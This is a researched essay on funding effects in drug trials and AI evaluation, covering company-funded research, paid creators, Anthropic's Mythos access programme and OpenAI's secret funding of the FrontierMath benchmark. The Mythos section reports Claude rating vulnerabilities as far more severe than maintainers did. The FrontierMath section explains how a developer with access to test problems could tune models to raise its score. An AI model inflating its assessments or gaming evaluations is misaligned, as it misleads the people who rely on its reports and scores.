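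## Company-funded research on drugs and on AI

In Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid reported less pollution than re-checks found. Researchers who use a company's money to test its product are in a similar position, and medicine has decades of evidence on such research. In drug research, there is strong evidence of a funding effect, which means that company-funded studies favour the funder more often than other studies do. In AI, researchers have mostly counted the papers and professors with ties to companies, which doesn't show whether those ties change anyone's conclusions.

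### Trials that drug companies pay for

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, is from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research.

Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on how well the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the shares among sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harm to patients, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

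The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). A reader who uses the usual checklist will therefore miss whatever causes the difference. Cochrane's reviewers also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, so a reader who skips to the conclusion is more likely to be misled.

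More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 company-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

Company money doesn't always raise the measured benefit, though. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies without company money measured larger benefits. Yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance. The company-sponsored studies may have measured smaller benefits because a company needs to know whether its drug works before paying for expensive human trials.

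These comparisons have the same weakness as simple comparisons of doctors who did and didn't accept lunches. A company may mainly fund trials of drugs it has good reason to think are effective. Its trials would then favour its drugs more often even if everyone involved were neutral.

### How every drug can beat its rivals

That explanation fails when rival companies test the same two drugs against each other and each company's trial favours its own drug. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, found this pattern among newer antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia. They hid the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two doctors, who did not know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the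 30. Peer review made no visible difference, since they picked the sponsor's drug in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts.

Two members of the team then read the full reports to see how this could have happened. They found several choices that a company could defend individually but that may have helped its drug.

The dose is the easiest to understand. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without helping patients more. Some trials still allowed up to 12 milligrams. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its trials, while competitors consistently used more. Trials involving olanzapine often capped its dose at 15 milligrams, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20.

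The choice of patients can matter as much. Doctors had been prescribing risperidone for more than five years when several of its rivals arrived, so some people entering a trial might already have tried it without success. Including them would put risperidone at a disadvantage, but the researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

A sponsor can also choose a competing drug and an outcome that favor its own drug. For example, a trial can compare weight gain between the sponsor's drug, already known to cause little, and a drug known to cause a lot. The result will be accurate, and it will predictably favor the sponsor's drug. Some trials aimed only to show that the sponsor's drug was no worse than the competing drug, and counted the two as equivalent if the sponsor's drug had just over 60% of the other's effect.

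Researchers then decide what to report. Heres and colleagues found papers that described favourable results in detail but left out unfavourable ones or gave them a brief sentence at the end. Some teams presented the same trial at several conferences under different lead authors, which could make it look like several independent trials.

None of this proves that the choices changed the results. The two readers knew who had sponsored each trial and were looking for anything that might have helped the sponsor. Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative, describe most of the problems as subtle, and say they saw no intentional attempt to mislead. They also note that company trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. One simple remedy they suggest is to ask the rival drug's maker what dose to use.

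Comparisons of AI models involve many of the same choices. A developer can compare its newest model with a rival's older one, give its own model more computing time per answer, or pick tasks that suit its own model. Asking the rival developer to choose its model's settings would be like asking the rival drug's maker to choose the dose.

### The same two drugs with different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured the funding effect by comparing differently funded trials of the same drugs. One example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993 and later paid to test against Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, but in only one of the three with other funding.

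Oostrom extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The trials of paroxetine against a placebo show how it works.

| Patients who improved | Maker involved in the trial | Maker not involved |
|---|---|---|
| On paroxetine | 47% | 25% |
| On a placebo | 31% | 23% |
| Paroxetine's advantage | 16 points | 2 points |

The funding effect in this case is 14 points, the difference between the two advantages. Subtracting the placebo figures removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered improvement in both groups, such as enrolling patients who were likely to recover anyway.

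Across all the drug pairs, a drug's advantage over its comparator was 49% larger when its maker was involved in the trial. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones. Both practices would distort a simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials, but neither can explain a difference that remains between trials of the same two drugs.

The effect was 39% for drug pairs with at least one trial that no company had sponsored, and 83% when companies had funded all the trials. When two rivals each fund a trial, the gap between their results can include each trial's bias toward its sponsor's drug. Comparing studies funded by two competing AI developers would have the same problem, so a comparison that includes an independently funded study is more useful.

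Most of the effect seems to come from trials that companies never published. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, while the link was weaker for other trials. Oostrom estimated that publishing every trial would shrink the effect by 50% to 90%. The estimate relies on strong assumptions about what the missing trials found, but a large role for selective publication would explain why standard checks don't detect the bias, since each published trial can be sound. Similarly, a company can hire several honest evaluators and publish only the favourable report. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began requiring trials to be registered in advance.

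High or low doses may still have mattered in the antipsychotic trials that Heres and colleagues studied, even if missing trials were the bigger problem for other drugs. Adjusting for dose, trial length and the kinds of patients enrolled barely changed Oostrom's estimate, but the margin of error is wide enough for these features to account for up to 45% of the effect. Antipsychotics also made up only about a quarter of Oostrom's data, and on their own they showed no statistically clear funding effect.

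### Counting company ties in AI research

The best-known early count of company funding among AI professors is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which covered 267 computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. The other 118 gave too little information, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The figure was 84% of the professors with known histories when past jobs, internships and graduate funding were also counted. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 of 33 had some financial tie.

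A tie of this kind may be an internship from 20 years ago, so the higher figures are weak evidence of present influence. The four universities are also among the richest in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them.

Later researchers counted papers with ties to companies, and their totals differ mainly because they looked for different kinds of ties. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of papers from ten AI conferences for company funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked authors' employers for 58,687 papers on language processing. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined funding in 104,226 papers, from many sciences, that cite foundation models, the large models that other people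 adapt or build on.

| What the researchers counted | Years | Share of papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| University papers that thank a company | 2015–2019 | 15–20% | Hagendorff and Meding |
| AI papers with company funding | 2018–2022 | 10% | Gnewuch and colleagues |
| Language-processing papers with a company author | 2000–2024 | 28% (over a third in 2024) | Bosten and Kleinberg |
| Papers citing foundation models, with private funding | 2018–2025 | 15% | Trišović and Sivaloganathan |

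The last figure includes charitable foundations, and 44% of the papers behind it had no funding statement. The 10% is a minimum because it counts only what authors chose to acknowledge. It also excludes NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, because the database didn't cover it.

Company involvement hasn't risen steadily. Gnewuch and colleagues found that the funded share reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that university and company researchers write AI preprints together much less often than they would if authors teamed up at random. This is unsurprising, since people tend to write with their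 colleagues, but it suggests that the two groups have not merged.

Companies may keep their influence even as their share of papers declines. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that large companies may be publishing more through their own channels. They also found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. The money may help researchers do work that others want to read, or companies may choose researchers who are already successful. Hagendorff and Meding cite research showing that established scientists are more likely to have industry partners.

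In the neighbouring field of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that 14% of authors had ties to Meta, and that a small number of academics accounted for much of the consistent funding and collaboration. So even when most researchers in a field have no company ties, the ones journalists and officials hear from most can have strong ones.

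### Why universities take the money

Universities have a good case for accepting company support. Research on language models requires data and computing power that few university laboratories can afford, so a professor who refuses a company's computing credits may have no other way to run an experiment. Trišović and Sivaloganathan cite evidence that conferences accept more papers from institutions with more specialised AI chips, and that other researchers cite those papers more. They also note that public research funding in the United States is shrinking, and that the country's public programme for sharing AI computing still has no permanent legal basis.

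The cost varies with the type of research. IBIB, the benchmark of business AI systems, cost $245.99 in model fees, which a university could easily pay. A study that trains or substantially changes a large model costs far more, so the argument from cost is stronger for building models than for running simple tests on them.

Companies also have things that researchers can't buy elsewhere. Bosten and Kleinberg list private data and a greater effect on society among researchers' reasons for working with companies. Abdalla and Abdalla, who are much more critical, concede that some systems are nearly impossible to study without the companies' permission. They want laws requiring companies to give unaffiliated academics access.

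Some company-funded research benefits everyone. Hagendorff and Meding found that fashionable machine-learning topics appeared in industry papers about two years before they appeared in university papers, and that social effects received no less attention in industry papers. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that privately funded research was more likely to involve modifying a model or building on it, which often takes more computing than using it unchanged. Banning company funding could reduce this work unless governments replaced the money.

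Companies can benefit from funding research even when the findings don't favour them. Bosten and Kleinberg mention public trust and access to future employees. A funder can also influence which questions researchers ask. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the tobacco industry's research council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Much of that research was good, and the industry could cite it as evidence of social responsibility. They admit that the comparison with technology companies is imperfect, because lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' motives, whereas they had no comparable documents about technology companies and do not claim to show intent.

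They do describe a leaked instruction from Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. That shows pressure on employees, and outside researchers with a Google grant may never face similar pressure. But Google has itself treated funding as a reason for suspicion. When the non-profit Campaign for Accountability criticized the company, Google questioned the work because Oracle, another technology company, funded the group.

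Disclosure would at least let readers judge for themselves. Bosten and Kleinberg noted in 2025 that the main association for language-processing research did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, though the same people had to do so in academic journals. They proposed that authors complete a statement or checkbox when submitting a paper.

### Two trials of coding assistants

Two well-known trials of AI coding tools seem to show a funding effect. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, reported in 2023 that developers who used it finished their work about 56% faster. In 2025 METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources on AI and software development, discusses both trials.

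The trials differed in their tasks and participants as well as in who ran them. GitHub tested a well-defined task. METR's 16 participants were experienced open-source developers working on mature codebases, where a change can break something elsewhere and checking the AI's output can take longer than writing the code. Farrag reports that less experienced developers tend to gain more speed from AI, so the choice of participants could also have widened the gap between the trials' results.

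The tools also differed. Copilot in 2023 mostly suggested the next lines of code as the developer typed. By 2025 developers could also discuss their code with a chatbot or ask an AI agent to make a series of changes. Newer tools should have helped METR's developers, so the tools alone are unlikely to explain the slower result. The task and the participants probably matter more, but two trials can't separate the effects of so many differences, including funding.

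However, the choice of task doesn't rule out a funding effect. A company that wants its assistant to look good has a reason to test it on the work the assistant does best, much as a drug company has a reason to choose a favourable dose. There is no evidence that GitHub chose its task for that reason, and a short, self-contained task is also easy to measure. METR's setting may have been unusually hard for the tools of the time. Each result could be accurate for the work tested but misleading about programming in general.

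Other studies don't divide neatly by funder either. Google, which sells AI tools, ran a trial with its own developers and measured a 21% gain in speed. But it also published an unfavourable result in its 2024 DORA report on software teams, which linked a 25% rise in AI use to a 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases. The two findings are compatible, because developers can write code faster while their teams release less reliable software.

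Both trials tested earlier tools, and agents can now take on much longer tasks, so neither the 56% nor the 19% is a good estimate of the effect of coding tools in late 2026.

METR's trial also shows that early adopters' reports can be unreliable even when nobody has paid for them. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and according to Farrag they still believed it had sped them up when measurements showed it had slowed them down. A company that collected their testimonials would have received honest but mistaken praise for the tool.

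### How to test for a funding effect in AI

Oostrom's method could work for AI. Researchers would collect studies that tested the same two models on the same kind of task but had different funders. Suppose model A solves 60% of problems and model B solves 50% in studies funded by A's developer, while A solves 56% and B solves 52% in independent studies. A's lead is 10 points in the funded studies and 4 points in the independent ones, so the funding effect is 6 points.

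AI models change much faster than drugs, which makes such comparisons harder to find. Prozac is the same molecule that American regulators approved in 1987, so trials decades apart can test the same thing. A developer may replace a model within months, and even evaluators who use the same version may give it different instructions or amounts of computing time. Models that anyone can download are easier to study because a later team can rerun the same version. Researchers would also need to find unpublished company-funded studies, since unpublished trials seem to explain much of the effect of company funding in medicine.

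Bosten and Kleinberg propose comparing individual researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would control for lasting differences between people, as Carey and colleagues did with doctors. But a researcher may join a company because they have come to admire its models, in which case the change of opinion came first.

If a developer had more qualified applicants for free computing than it could support, choosing among them by lottery would deal with that problem. The unsuccessful applicants would need credits of equal value from a neutral source. Otherwise, any difference between the groups might come from the amount of computing they had rather than from who paid for it. Reviewers who did not know the funder could then rate what each paper concluded about the developer's models, with the models' names hidden, as Heres and colleagues did with drugs. Both groups would have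 to register their studies at the start so that unpublished results also counted.

Trišović and Sivaloganathan's study comes fairly close to this question, but it measures which models researchers use, not how favourably they judge them. Papers supported by cloud or model credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Papers whose authors received hardware or time on shared supercomputers were more likely to use them. One explanation is that researchers can spend a company's credits only on what that company offers, while a donated computer can run any downloadable model. Another is that researchers who already wanted to use closed models applied for the credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan adjusted for field and year but could not separate these explanations, and they describe the link as an association.

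Even if the credits changed which models researchers chose, that would not mean their conclusions were biased, but it could affect whether others can check them. When a paper relies on a model that only its developer can run, outside researchers may be unable to repeat the work once the developer withdraws that version.

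## Paid creators, chosen first users and partner consultancies in AI

Developers pay creators to show AI products to the public, choose which organisations may use a model before its release, and form partnerships with consultancies that advise business buyers. In each case, people with ties to the developer give others their first account of a product. Journalists and researchers have learned something about the scale of these arrangements but very little about their effects.

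### What developers pay creators

In February 2026 CNBC reported that Microsoft and Google had paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each to promote AI tools over several months. Citing the same report, Shibu (2026) writes in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* that many AI brands pay up to $100,000 for a post in a shorter campaign. Some creators also get early access to tools, travel and invitations to events.

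Plunkett's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* attributes the $600,000 figure to one unnamed person familiar with the deals. Most deals are probably much smaller. Megan Lieu, a business creator, says her largest contracts are normally around $30,000. Her biggest sponsorship so far was with the AI developer Anthropic. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. *Even $500,000 can't win over social media influencers*, a news story that a cryptocurrency exchange reposted, says the company flies creators to events and gives them early access.

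Some of this promotion looks like ordinary advertising. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers, chats with Microsoft's Copilot about dating, travel and imposter syndrome. Edelman filmed them with the Copilot team, and most appeared on Copilot's own TikTok account, which had about 176,000 followers. *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* (Angelo, 2026) reports that companies also hire promoters as employees, at salaries of up to $400,000.

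Other sponsored videos look more like reviews because the creator uses the product for real work, such as fixing a program with a coding assistant. These videos can teach viewers something useful, but a creator who picks the task and edits the video can easily leave out failed attempts, and viewers can't tell how many there were.

Jack Lepiarz, a creator with more than 7 million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote AI image tools and says he rejects all AI deals because the technology will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. Refusals like his leave sponsored work to creators with fewer objections, so sponsored videos would be more favourable to AI than average even if the money never changed anyone's mind.

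There is no good estimate of how much payment changes what creators say about AI, or what their followers then buy. The figures for key opinion leaders in medicine don't transfer easily, because the colleagues in Agha and Zeltzer's study shared patients with the paid doctor, while a creator's followers are mostly strangers. Each follower may be much harder to influence than a colleague, but a creator can have millions of followers.

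### When early access has to be disclosed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against deceptive advertising, and its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how it applies that law to creators. A creator who endorses a product must disclose any connection to the seller that could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement, if a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about or expect that connection.

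Free early access can be such a connection. The FTC lists "early access to a product", along with money and free products, among the benefits that may need disclosure, whether or not the company asked for praise in return. In one FTC example, a toolmaker sends a woodworking creator an expensive lathe in the hope of a mention. If the creator praises the lathe in a video, they should say it was free. A creator who gets a new AI model a week before everyone else, and whose income depends on being first, seems to be in the same position.

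Early access doesn't always have to be disclosed, though. If a brand gives a free sample to all its customers and nobody expects a review, the FTC does not treat a shopper's unprompted praise as an endorsement. By the same reasoning, someone in a large public trial of a chatbot probably has nothing to disclose.

The disclosure need not include the amount paid, but it must describe the tie accurately. In an example from the FTC, a reviewer's disclosure is inadequate because it mentions receiving a 99-cent app for free but not the $50 paid for the review. A video that mentions early access but not a fee is presumably inadequate too. The disclosure must also be impossible to miss, so a line on the creator's profile page or behind a link labelled "more" is not enough. The company must tell creators about these duties and check that they comply, and it can be liable if they don't.

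The FTC considers disclosure insufficient in two situations. A website that sells higher places in its product rankings deceives readers even if it discloses the payments. Disclosure is also not enough when reviewers believe a negative review will have bad consequences for them. The FTC's example is a seller that pays shoppers $30 each for reviews on its own site, but a creator who expects to lose early access after a harsh video has a similar reason to hold back. That expectation would be hard to prove, because a developer can simply stop sending invitations.

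The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law, not regulations. The FTC can investigate a company that ignores them and take it to court.

### How often creators disclose, and what a label does

Most sponsored posts seem to carry no disclosure. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) examines more than 100 million Twitter posts about a large set of brands and estimates that 96% of the sponsored ones were undisclosed. The estimate depends on how the researchers inferred which undisclosed posts were sponsored, but even their most cautious classification gave 82%. The share fell only slightly over time, although regulators had become stricter.

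European authorities checked 576 creators instead of individual posts. According to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024), 97% published commercial content, and 20% systematically disclosed it. This disclosure rate is better than the Twitter estimate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because some of the other creators may have disclosed part of the time.

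National law appears to affect how creators disclose advertising. In *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024) studied a million posts by 400 creators in the United States, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands, and connected differences in disclosure with national legislation. German courts had heard many cases about hidden advertising. The Netherlands has the same European rules on unfair practices, but its courts had not yet applied them to creators.

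Bertaglia and colleagues also found that sponsored posts drew fewer likes and comments on average than other posts, but that properly disclosing the sponsorship did not reduce engagement further. This weakens one excuse for leaving out the label. It is weaker evidence on whether labels protect anyone, because a viewer can like a video and distrust it, or ignore it and still remember the product. Viewers may recognise advertisements without a label, although INFORMS's *New Study Finds that Over 95% of Sponsored Influencer Posts on Twitter* (2025), a summary of the Twitter research, reports that many consumers cannot. The creators also chose which posts to label, so the comparison is not an experiment.

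None of these studies looked at AI products separately. AI companies may comply more or less often than clothing brands, and a label on a video about an AI product may have a different effect. The laboratory research on advisers gives some reason for pessimism, since people who knew about a conflict of interest didn't discount the advice enough.

### Why Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos

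On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would share through a programme called Project Glasswing but not release to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that Mythos could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into software. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had released it to everyone at once, attackers could have used such flaws before anyone repaired them.

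Anthropic named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave model access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, and Anthropic included their findings in the announcement. The first accounts of the model therefore came from Anthropic and organisations it had chosen. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who suspected hype and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves.

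One early tester with no product to sell, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones and significantly better at multi-step simulated attacks.

### What Epoch AI found

In June the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Early publicity had often treated these two skills as one.

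To measure skill at exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. This supports Anthropic's security reason for limiting access. Some sceptics had claimed Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. People with access to the current version would have noticed the difference sooner.

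The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, a partner that makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos on a par with elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw. Another partner, Palo Alto Networks, reported a year's worth of one kind of security testing in under three weeks, but its report covered several advanced models, including OpenAI's.

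But the partners had also received a great deal of free computing. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money running them. A partner could honestly report finding more flaws than ever without knowing whether the model or the budget was responsible. The programmers in METR's trial were also honestly mistaken about their own speed.

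The clearest dissent came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He found that only one of five flaws reported by Mythos was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. He saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. This doesn't show that the partners exaggerated, because curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world and other AI tools had already searched it for flaws.

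Epoch AI's review was independent, but some of its benchmark scores came from organizations with access to the model: Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and XBOW, a security company.

### What VulnCheck counted

VulnCheck, a security firm, was much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By November 2 Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, but its public ledger listed only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck found that 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and that attackers had exploited two of them.

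In *Glasswing* (2026), the German site KIberblick checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found them correct but one of them misleading. The ledger's 217 left out many of the 629 findings for which maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, had published fixes. The percentages below differ considerably depending on which figure is used.

| How fixes are counted | Number | Share of all findings | Share of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers |
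|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | 217 | 0.6% | 4% |
| Maintainers have published a fix | 629 | 1.7% | 12% |

Both rows cover only open-source software. When Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own products and repairs it without disclosing it, the ledger doesn't record the fix, so outsiders can measure only part of what the programme achieved. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence that the danger was overstated, because a programme that got flaws repaired in time would also produce a low number.

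Criticism of the severity ratings holds up better. Anthropic had used Claude to rate how serious each flaw was. In an earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude put 91.5% of these findings in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. The gap matters because the early publicity emphasised how many of the flaws were serious.

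Anthropic also reported that 94.2% of findings were genuine. KIberblick notes that this figure covers the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total, and counts duplicates as genuine. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it did not have enough people to check everything. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Of 34 later reports that curl assessed or published, 19 described no vulnerability.

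The critics have interests as well. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and ended its analysis with an advertisement for its products, as KIberblick points out. KIberblick runs its own AI search for software flaws and compares it favourably with Anthropic's. Both published their figures, so readers can check the calculations without trusting either of them.

### The security reason and its side effect

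Anthropic had a good reason to keep Mythos from the public, and Epoch AI's results on exploits strengthen it. The decision also determined which organisations could describe the model from experience, and several of them had a commercial interest in it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud services through which participants could later pay to use Mythos, and companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks the model made more worrying.

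These ties don't show that anyone exaggerated. The organisations maintain software that much of the world relies on, which gave Anthropic an obvious reason to choose them regardless of how favourable they would be. By contrast, the drug companies that took heart specialists to lunch seem to have picked doctors who were easy to persuade.

A developer that limits access for security still chooses who gets access. The AI Security Institute's test shows that an evaluator with nothing to sell could examine the model without a public release. Anthropic could have admitted a few more such evaluators under the same security conditions and let them publish their findings on launch day. Every additional user adds some risk of a leak, but a handful of researchers would have added little risk when more than 50 organisations already had access.

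Anthropic loosened the restriction over time. In June 2026, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that about 150 more organisations would join, and in October it let security teams apply for different levels of access. By then the first accounts had been public for months. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had published an explainer video within days of the original announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%.

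Epoch AI measured the model and VulnCheck measured the repairs, but neither tried to measure whether being chosen made partners more favourable. Doctors prescribed more of a drug after its maker bought them lunch, which is a reason to suspect a similar effect here. However, a bank that tests its own software can check what it has been told far more easily than a doctor can.

### Consultancies with a developer as partner

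Large companies often ask a consultancy which AI system to buy and how to use it. Some of the biggest consultancies are also partners of AI developers. Bain announced an alliance with OpenAI in 2023, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 of its staff. Such arrangements can give the consultancy training and technical help, and they give the developer access to the consultancy's clients.

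The partnership has advantages for clients. Consultants who use a system every day know where it fails, and the developer's engineers can answer questions that a client couldn't answer alone. But the consultancy usually earns more if the client goes ahead. If it charges $200,000 for advice on whether to adopt a system and would earn $5 million for installing it, advising the client to wait would cost it $5 million, whether or not the developer paid it anything.

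A consultancy that partners with several developers has less reason to favour one of them, but just as much reason to recommend buying something. It may also favour the buyer, who hires it. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, people's judgments leaned towards whoever had hired them. A consultancy that recommends a bad system may also lose that client for good.

Nobody appears to have measured which pull is stronger in AI. That would require comparing the advice that partner and non-partner consultancies give similar clients, and most of this advice is confidential. The concern about consultancies is therefore an inference from studies of paid doctors and Gujarat's auditors.

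The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover promotional messages, so their disclosure rules could apply when a consultancy publicly praises a partner's model, but probably not when it makes a confidential recommendation to one client. The client can protect itself by contract instead. It can ask what the consultancy earns from each developer, and it can bar the firm that chooses the system from also installing it.

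## FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

A mathematics test should be harder for a developer to influence than a consultant's advice or a creator's video, because each answer is either right or wrong, but a developer that pays for the questions may get to see them. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI, the research group that later reviewed the evidence on Mythos, to create a benchmark called FrontierMath. The public learned of the payment only on the day OpenAI announced a record score. There is good evidence that the secrecy wronged some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, but much less evidence that OpenAI's access distorted the score.

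### How the funding came out

Epoch AI wanted problems that were too hard for existing models and could not have appeared in any model's training data. In September 2024, Epoch AI hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to work on the project, according to Scientific American. More than 60 mathematicians contributed unpublished problems, each with a definite answer that a computer could check. Earlier models solved no more than about 2% of them. Epoch AI's first paper on the benchmark, published in November, did not name OpenAI as the funder.

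On December 20 OpenAI announced o3 and said the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath's problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI updated its paper the same day with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark".

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor known as Meemi complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. According to AINews, Meemi thought contractors should have been able to consider, before taking the work, whether it might help a company build more capable AI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that the group should have "pushed harder for the ability to be transparent".

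### What OpenAI owned and what Epoch AI could say

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could read every problem, and every solution except those to a held-out set of 50. (A held-out set is a part of a test that the benchmark maker keeps from developers, in whole or in part.) Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including OpenAI's rivals.

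In his apology, Besiroglu had described the held-out set as if it already existed. But Epoch AI said in its fuller account that it was still finalising the set, so the set could not have been used to check o3's score in December.

OpenAI later paid for a harder group of problems, called Tier 4, and Epoch AI held back a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how the private problems were divided at that time.

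| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | Problems OpenAI could read | Solutions OpenAI could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Tier 4 has the stronger protection. A company that can read a problem can hire a mathematician to solve it, even without the official solution.

The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. A confidentiality clause like this lets the funder decide when readers learn of a conflict of interest. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of how companies use benchmarks, says both organisations agreed to the secrecy. That is a fair description of the contract, but it leaves out Epoch AI's request to disclose earlier.

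Epoch AI said the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so the clause doesn't explain everything it left unsaid. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI had told some contributors about the sponsorship, without naming the company, but had not done so systematically.

OpenAI promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI could have enforced a written promise more easily, though outsiders would still have found it hard to check. A promise about training also does not cover every use of a test, because a company can try successive versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score without training on the answers. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath at all to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

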